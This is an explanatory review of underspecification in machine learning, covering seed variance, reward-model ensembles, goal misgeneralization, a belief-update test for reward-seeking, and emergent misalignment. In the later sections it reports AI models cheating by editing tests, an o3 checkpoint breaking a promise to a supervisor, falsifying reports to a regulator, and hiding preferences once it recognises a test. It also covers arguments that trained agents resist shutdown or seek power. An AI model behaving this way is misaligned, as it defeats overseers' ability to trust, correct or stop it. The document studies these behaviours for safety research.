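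### Genes, eyes, skin and kidneys

The same team found underspecification in a much simpler type of model. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so almost any variant in a cluster predicts about as well as the others, and analysts usually keep one per cluster. The team built 1,000 scores by choosing different variants from the clusters, using data from mostly British members of the UK Biobank, a large health database.

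The scores performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied much more on people the team classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard rule for picking representative variants did slightly better than random picks in the British group and no better in the other. This is probably because variants that people inherit together in one population are not always inherited together in another, so a variant that merely accompanies the real cause in Britain can predict poorly elsewhere.

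The evidence from medical imaging is more uneven. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of pictures from that camera did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for pictures from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

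Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary more on some skin types than others. When the team shuffled the skin-type labels to see what chance would produce, only one of the four types stood out (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, there is about an 11% chance of at least one p-value that low even if skin type makes no difference, so this is weak evidence, and the team calls the analysis exploratory.

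In the kidney study, the requirement was harder to state. The team trained 15 versions of a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with five seeds for each of three network designs. A developer may want the predictions to depend on the patient's body rather than on hospital routine, such as when nurses take blood. To test this, the team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Performance fell and became more variable. Two copies that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

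As the team notes, kidney function varies during the day, so some change might be legitimate. But this variation would not explain why two copies of one model changed different decisions. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, which suggests that developers could have removed this dependence without losing accuracy.

### Seeds in language models

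D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models. They pretrained BERT five times on general text, with a new seed each time, and then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on a specific task) 20 times. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all the models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The team then changed the pronoun's gender in sentences about people with various occupations, where the correct answer did not depend on gender. Across the models, the correlation between gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

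Accuracy hardly predicted this correlation, so a model does not have to rely on stereotypes to do the task well. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, so pretraining had already influenced that reliance.

These experiments date from 2020 and used a model with only 340 million parameters. Later studies find that average scores are usually stable across seeds, but individual answers and results on narrow tests are less so. In *PolyPythias*, only two of 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had shown sudden jumps in error during training. But runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual science questions, with a kappa of about 0.5. If the runs chose each of four options equally often, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and this kappa would mean they gave the same answer about 63% of the time. Fehlauer and colleagues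 found the most disagreement on rare words, where runs differed more at the end of training than at the start.

The *PolyPythias* runs also varied a lot on tests of gender bias. The team suspects that the tests are unreliable, perhaps because they contain too few questions or poor ones, and that the models' actual bias differs less than their scores do. The same could be true of the 3.35-point range on the stereotype test. A spread in scores is evidence about the models only if the test measures the requirement well.

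*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It tests whether training a language model on artificial sequences first improves the final model. Across three seeds, the gain on a broad set of tasks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The estimated effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

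Seeds can affect safety too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made the models it tested more harmful with every seed. In the most extreme case, one small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. A developer with a limit of 0.75 might therefore approve or reject the model depending on the seed.

Studies of the largest models are lacking mainly because each new pretraining seed requires paying for another full training run. For the same reason, the 2026 study on artificial sequences repeated only a small part of its experiments, even though its models had at most a few billion parameters.

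### Reward models that agree until training begins

Using a reward model to train a language model creates a distribution shift. The reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, but as the language model trains, it begins to write answers unlike those in the comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Helping or Herding?* with groups of 25 reward models, built from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each. They made such a group for each of three model sizes and three tasks: summarising online posts, giving helpful answers, and summarising news without factual errors.

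The 25 reward models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. The largest models, for instance, averaged 71.4% on the online posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the team used the reward models to pick the best of 16 new answers, two models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time for the online posts and the helpful answers. Models from the same pretraining run made the same choice more often. When the team trained a language model to earn higher rewards, the reward models' rankings of its answers became less alike, especially if their pretraining seeds differed.

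The pretraining seed here also determined which part of a huge text collection each model learned from, so the effect is not due to random starting values alone. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed how much pretraining matters by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based one favored variants of "Love". The same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons.

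Neither answer has to be considered a mistake. But if a developer requires that the reward model add no values beyond those in the human comparisons, at least one of the two models fails, because their answers differ. Christian and colleagues found similar differences across ten leading reward models and in reward models they trained themselves under identical conditions.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

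One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this helps. They used the largest reward models to pick the best of many summaries of the online posts, then used an even larger reward model to compare the winner with an ordinary summary from the same language model. The larger model scored the winner higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when the pick came from averaging five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when the five had different pretraining seeds.

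But averaging the rewards did not remove every flaw. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and labellers had shown no preference for them. After training with the averaged reward, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them less likely to contain factual errors but also less useful. In each case, all five reward models gave higher scores to the changed outputs. The team suggests that these outputs were so far from the training data that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

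Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the relevant mathematics. Suppose J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has this variance:

variance of the average = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging ten models reduces the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.5, ten models reduce it only to 0.55σ², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for a language model trained on the averaged reward. As developers add reward models, the language model's quality approaches what the reward models' shared average view would produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. If that shared view is wrong, adding reward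 models makes the language model learn the wrong thing more reliably.

Disagreement between the reward models does not reveal the error they share. Suppose three models score an answer 7, 8 and 9. If its true quality is 8, their errors are −1, 0 and +1, and the average is right. If its true quality is 3, their errors are 4, 5 and 6, and the average is 5 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as a human check or a known correct answer.

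In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because the team measured errors against another AI judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors that all four share. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers were known, five judges averaged together picked a correct solution for 10% of the problems. A typical single judge did so for about 7%, and a perfect judge would have done so for 37%.

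*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure during training. Its language model learned mathematics with the average verdict of four evaluator models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging equally good models is not guaranteed to work, because some of them may generalise badly. They suggest averaging only models that meet the stated requirements. This removes a habit the models share, such as writing lists, only if a requirement covers it.

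### Failures that nobody thought to test

Stress tests can only reveal failures of requirements that somebody thought to state. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that good coverage is a major challenge. Among the 100 BERT models, scores on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated, so a model that copes with spelling mistakes may still fail on antonyms. They also analysed a simplified, very wide neural network mathematically and found that, for any one such network, a small shift in the inputs can triple its error while barely affecting another network with the same held-out error. Each network is vulnerable to shifts in a different direction, so no fixed list of shifts can cover them all. However, these shifts are worst cases chosen to defeat a particular network, and ordinary changes in the inputs may never come close to them.

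One reply is that developers need to test only what a particular use depends on. A clinic can list its cameras, its patients and the errors it cannot accept. Such a list is much harder to write for a general-purpose language model.

Developers can also test for problems they have not identified by using data from the place where people will use the model. To test an eye-disease model on a new camera, the team needed only pictures from that camera with correct diagnoses, and did not have to know whether colour, sharpness or lighting would cause trouble. A requirement about the result can cover many possible causes of failure, but only those that occur in the data.

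The set of requirements can also grow with experience. D'Amour and colleagues recommend developing good ways to build stress tests for each application rather than relying on a few standard benchmarks. Eisenstein and colleagues discovered the lists by reading the language model's answers rather than through a planned test, but a simple text search could then count lists in every later version. Somebody has to notice a failure before adding a test for it, and looking for cases on which equally good models disagree can speed this up.

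D'Amour and colleagues conclude from the BERT experiments that a stress-test result applies to an individual trained model, not to its design or training method. However thorough the original tests were, developers therefore have to repeat them whenever they retrain the model, even if they change only the random seed.

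## Different goals that fit the same training

An agent can fail in a new situation because it can no longer act competently or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training, an expert program moved another player through the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow that player. When the team turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a player that always took a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before, but it kept following that player even though it could see that it was losing more and more points.

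Getting stuck was a loss of competence, while following the wrong player was goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its designers did not intend. The reward was correct, because the agent earned points only for the right order. But in training, following the other player earned the same points as working out the order would have, so nothing favoured the intended goal. The agent that followed the wrong player ended far below zero, whereas one that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

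### Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization if the model could achieve the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. A model counts as able to do a task if a better prompt or a little further training would bring the ability out, though they call this account of ability provisional. Behaviour fits a goal if it amounts to doing some task well. The agent with the upside-down view was not doing any recognisable task well, so its failure does not qualify. The definition does not depend on what the model wants or represents internally.

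Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization and a more mathematical definition. They compare how probable an agent's path is if it pursues some reward and if it follows a fixed rule without any goal. If the agent scores badly and its path is more probable under the explanation with a goal, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues added the condition that the agent must have been able to achieve the intended goal.

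### The goals compatible with training

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" recommend the same actions in every training level. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the collection of all such goals the training-compatible goal set:

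G = { θ : in every state visited in training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under θ }

Here θ lists a reward for each state. Training does not constrain the rewards of states that the agent could not have reached from the training levels. In CoinRun, these include every state where the coin is not at the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to count how many compatible goals would lead an agent to avoid being switched off. Suppose the agent meets an off switch in a situation unlike any in training. If it does not use the switch, it can reach any of nine other new states and return to that state repeatedly. A goal that favours switching off must give the "off" state a higher reward than each of the nine, because the agent could have collected any of those rewards repeatedly. Swapping the reward of the "off" state with that of one of the nine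 creates a goal that still fits the training, since neither state occurred there, but under which the agent does better by staying on. The nine possible swaps give nine such goals for every goal that favours switching off, so at least 90% of the goals favour staying on. With n states instead of nine, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent values later rewards nearly as much as immediate ones, and that nothing from training is reachable from the new situation. To turn the count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal from the set at random. The experiments by Langosco and colleagues give reason to doubt this random choice, because the same wrong goals appeared with several random seeds, so training strongly favoured some compatible goals over others.

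Retraining with new seeds, one of the checks for underspecification, would have given little warning about CoinRun because the copies behaved alike. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, for instance because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. "Keep moving right" is simpler than "find the coin, wherever it is", but this explains the result only after the fact.

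### When a difference in goals does no harm

The two CoinRun goals are interchangeable if the coin will always be at the end. If it is elsewhere in one level out of a thousand, an agent that runs to the end loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 points per level on average. A player who wants a high average score can ignore that loss. The difference between the goals matters if the rare coin that isn't at the end is worth far more than the others, or if the agent will be used mainly in levels where the coin is elsewhere.

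In the apples-and-shields game of Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Shields earn no points, so the best strategy is to collect them while there are monsters and then concentrate on apples. The team trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games.

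The short games gave some information about the right goal, since the agent ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield, but an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in them too. Longer games helped because they contained a new kind of situation, in which play continued after the last monster had gone. This happened often in games of 100 steps, and an agent trained on them behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps.

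A lasting preference for shields is harmless if games end after 25 steps or if new monsters keep arriving. It can be harmless even in a long game without monsters if it only affects which of two equally quick routes the agent takes to the next apple. It does harm when the agent gives up apples for shields, and the number of apples lost measures the harm.

Sometimes nobody has specified which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. This is a failure if the designers wanted lines, a success if they wanted yellow things, and acceptable either way if they do not care. Somebody has to ask the designers which they wanted, because no red line or yellow gem ever appeared in training and so the training reward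 cannot distinguish these cases.

Shah and colleagues found a milder example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question every time. This wastes a few seconds of a user's time, but it could halt a program that has to answer thousands of requests with no person present.

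### Situations that distinguish two goals

Designers can correct a wrong goal by adding training situations in which pursuing it earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but the designers already knew which wrong goal to look for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies how to find such situations without that knowledge.

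The paper calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the intended one. Training on these levels can never discourage an agent from pursuing the rival goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the rival goal scores more than C below the maximum under the intended goal.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, if it never finds the cheese by accident. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, which means it can stop at the corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is in the corner in only 5% of the mazes where people use the mouse, its average falls to 0.05.

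The paper's first theorem generalizes this. Scores lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and ε the shortfall that training tolerates. A policy that pursues the rival goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can return such a policy. At least one of the policies that training can return then loses more than βC on average in use, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in use. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

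Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, another part of the training program, to search for the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and trains the agent on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it.

The second theorem guarantees that this works if both parts perform well enough. A policy that always finds the cheese by the best route has no regret in any maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of these mazes. This assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze (the bound is weaker otherwise) and that the mazes in use are among those the adversary can choose.

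The adversary selects levels for high regret rather than unusual behaviour, so it has no incentive to choose a level where two goals lead to different actions of equal value. If a mouse can reach the cheese equally fast by going left or right, its regret is zero either way. The method therefore focuses on differences that are harmful as measured by the reward and ignores the rest.

The team tested ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, in three kinds of maze:

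| Environment | Intended goal | Rival goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained in the ordinary way still navigated mazes well but increasingly pursued the rival goal. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these environments, so nobody can tell from the goals alone how much variety will be enough.

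In Cheese in the Corner, every version of minimax-regret training succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which edited promising mazes and was given the best possible score for each, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the team tested, down to one in 100,000. In most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible score. When the program had to estimate it from the highest score the agent had ever achieved, the same method did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the program underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible score there and chose the wrong levels.

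The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels. In the maze with the gem and the red line, the designers would first have to decide what each is worth. If they get this wrong, the adversary will thoroughly train the agent to have the wrong preference.

### Goals that no rewarded situation can separate

Minimax-regret training cannot remove one rival goal, doing whatever earns the reward. Models can learn that a grader, such as a program that runs tests on their code, scores their work. A model that pursues high scores behaves like one that pursues the intended task wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Its regret, measured by that same reward, is zero. Where the grader makes mistakes, the model that pursues scores earns more reward than the one that pursues the task.

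The behavioral selection model, an argument from 2025, extends this point to other motives. It starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever inside a model led to rewarded actions. Take a coding model whose reward depends on passing tests and pleasing a reward model. At least three kinds of motive would earn it the highest reward:

- It may want reward, or something closely tied to reward.
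- It may want something in the distant future, such as a world with as many paperclips as possible, and score well so that its developers will deploy it with that aim intact.
- It may have no overall aim, only a collection of habits such as passing tests and writing code that looks tidy, which together produce high scores.

A model with a distant goal, a model that wants reward, and a model with a collection of habits would all write the same code in training. Once deployed, the model with a distant goal has a reason to gain power and weaken human control, since power helps with almost any such goal. The model that wants reward will probably keep doing what a grader would approve of, though it may behave unpredictably when no grader is present. The third model's behavior depends on which habits it has.

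Developers hope the model is motivated to write code that does what the user asked, but that motive earns less reward than these three wherever the tests are faulty. This is a structural failure, like the skin cancer classifiers' reliance on surgical ink, and the developers have to fix the reward.

Developers can separate some of these motives by convincingly offering a model a high reward for a harmful act. A model that wants only reward accepts, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards, so accepting reveals a problem. Refusing is hard to interpret, because a model could refuse either to get deployed or to avoid causing harm.

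The argument has a gap, which its proponents acknowledge, because high reward is only one influence on which motive a model ends up with. Others include what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning, how simple a motive is, and the order of the model's training tasks. Many current models finish training without using tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. We also can't infer much from the number of possible goals unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. This weakens some people's argument that harmful distant goals are likely because there are so many of them, just as it weakens conclusions drawn from counting the goals compatible with CoinRun.

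In a later clarification, the model's main author wished the original had stressed that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which may be the main cause of its motives. Motives could also change after deployment as copies of an AI share memories and influence each other, much as culture changes people. The claim that all three kinds of motive lead to the same behaviour in training assumes that only one behaviour earns the highest reward.

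More varied training, which helped in CoinRun, may make reward-seeking more likely. Each new kind of task can break a narrow habit such as "run to the end", but pursuing reward works in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it starts out very rare. This supports the reasoning but doesn't show how much variety a real system would need. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test such arguments on real training runs.

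### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every rewarded situation, researchers can still tell them apart by changing what the model believes is rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Like a stress test with matched pairs, their method changes one thing, in this case a belief, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

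1. The team picks a choice with no correct answer. A Python program can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, for example, and both work.
2. A language model writes thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and blog posts. In one set, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
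3. The team trains one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what graders and users like, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the team counts how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − rate(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

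If one copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the other in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points and the model sides with the grader. A negative gap means it sides with users. For most comparisons, the team converts the rates to log-odds, ln(rate/(1 − rate)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The documents must describe opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users could follow the grader because it assumed that users agreed. When the documents describe users and the grader as disagreeing, that assumption can no longer explain why the model follows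 the grader.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

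Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models for a stronger check. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the cheating models seem to have become more sensitive to graders in general.

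### A promise to a supervisor

The team then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run targeted capability and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the o3 that the public used. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read about preferences. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

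Next, the team replaced coding style with a choice that people do care about. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the work without it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

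| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished work. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour a great deal. A similar pattern appeared in a separate task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The low rate of 9% is therefore not proof that the model is honest. A developer who saw only that result might trust a model that would break most of its promises if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

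The tests of coding style show how a harmless choice can reveal a harmful difference. Nobody minds whether a program uses a loop or a comprehension, so if two models differed only in that habit, an overseer would be right to ignore it. But a model that switches style to match the grader's wishes and against the users' shows that it follows the grader when the two conflict, and the same tendency can determine whether it keeps a promise. The choice is a better test because neither style is more correct or more ethical, so a consistent switch is hard to explain by anything except the beliefs that the team changed.

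An overseer therefore has to ask separately whether an output matters and whether the reason for it matters. Following the grader's preference in loops would be harmless if the model deferred to the grader only when users had no preference, or only in matters of style. The tests with promises and reports rule out both possibilities for the late o3 checkpoint.

### What the belief test can miss

A model that recognises the test can adjust its answer to it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of a model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. Teaching the beliefs through documents makes the test harder to recognise than stating them in a prompt does, but a more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs and hide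 its preferences.

A small gap is also difficult to interpret. The team had to revise its documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to use beliefs that they could recall when asked directly. If a model shows no gap, it may not seek reward, or the beliefs may not have taken hold. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have made it a reward-seeker, but the test may also have been weaker than the original.

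The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training on documents could also have changed the models in ways the team did not check. The test compares only the parties named in it, so it would not reveal a model that sides with the grader against users but follows OpenAI's written rules above both.

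### Why training picks one rule for narrow data

None of this explains why training settles on one rule when several fit. Researchers have studied this question in language models through emergent misalignment, a surprising effect in which a model fine-tuned to misbehave in one narrow area begins to misbehave in others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount an experiment of this kind in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws, the model called for the eradication of humanity and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

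Training examples that consist entirely of bad medical advice fit both the rule "give bad medical advice" and the rule "give bad advice about everything". The two rules differ only on questions outside medicine, which the training never includes. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations of why models often learn something like the broader rule. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous character that the model learned in pretraining, the model may respond to the intention that the examples imply, or the broader rule may be easier for training to reach. Researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against one another.

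In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower rules that fit the data equally well. In most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more harmful its answers to unrelated questions became. The team also fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. Among variants that fitted the data equally well, none was clearly better behaved than the others. This suggests that the preference for the broad rule is hard to change, but varying the step size explores only a small part of what training could produce. The team notes that its runs may all have reached the same kind of solution.

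Their other results suggest that the outcome depends partly on the model before fine-tuning. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be from the original model's internal activity while it read a question. They also fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misbehaviour than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Those answers contained no harmful character to imitate, so part of the effect may come from models losing some of their earlier safety training.

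Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The further a question was from the data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This pattern did not appear when they prompted a model to play an evil character. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the team averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the part of the network with the best fit. But the pattern also appeared in many other parts of the network.

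The form of the examples matters as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the substance the same. Across their models and datasets, these format changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers also led to misbehaviour elsewhere, so a developer who is reasonably indifferent to a model's taste in music still has reason to care whether the model trains on such examples.

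Some of the reported effects are fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and more risky advice then barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could again misalign the model. The model may have been learning answer length as well as safety, since both fitted the original examples. The researchers also found that sudden changes inside the network, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their results cast more doubt on how researchers have explained and reversed it than on whether it happens.

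The usual way of measuring the effect adds to the uncertainty. Many studies use at most about fifty questions, some fewer than ten, and have a language model judge the answers, so the reported rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the score cutoff. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items, which measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They leave out items from the same area as the fine-tuning data and check whether the model has just become less capable. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

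Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. A single misalignment score can therefore hide important differences, just as a single accuracy score can. The team fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so the results do not show how much of this variety comes from the random seed. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some remedies hide misalignment without removing it. The treated models pass the standard tests but misbehave again when the prompt contains certain cues.

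## Whether arbitrary decisions harm people when no model is worse

When a bank uses a model to approve loans, the bank is the principal, and it may be indifferent between two equally accurate models that earn it the same profit. An applicant whom only one of them would accept is not indifferent, and could object as follows:

1. The two models are equally accurate.
2. One would approve this applicant's loan and the other would refuse it.
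3. The bank has no reason to prefer the model that refuses.
4. A bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant a reason for deciding this way and not the other.
5. The bank therefore cannot justify the refusal to the applicant.

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) defends a version of this argument. It explains that accuracy used to seem a sufficient justification because people assumed only one model could be the most accurate. It cites a study of 500,000 US credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores from the three credit bureaus that differed by at least 50 points. If the bureaus had similar information and predicted equally well, much of that difference came from the choice of model.

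Explaining a refusal does not answer the objection. Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US lending law required lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. A lender can truthfully say that an applicant's income was too low, even if an equally accurate model would have accepted that income. The applicant then knows how the model reached its answer but still doesn't know why the lender used that model.

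### Whether the bank owes a reason

Premise 4 is the most disputed. One opposing view, which Black and colleagues reject, is that an arbitrary decision by a single company wrongs nobody who can go elsewhere. A lender with a badly chosen model loses money, but applicants have no right to a lender that runs its business well. A lender that refuses people because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong is discrimination, which would be just as wrong if it were profitable. Even without premise 4, explanations help applicants correct false records, improve their chances and detect discrimination.

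Fair lotteries are another problem for the argument. Suppose a city has 100 flats for 300 equally needy families and allocates them by lottery. The city can explain why it held a lottery, but it can't give a losing family any reason why that family lost and its neighbours won. If decisions about individuals always needed such a reason, every lottery would be unjustified.

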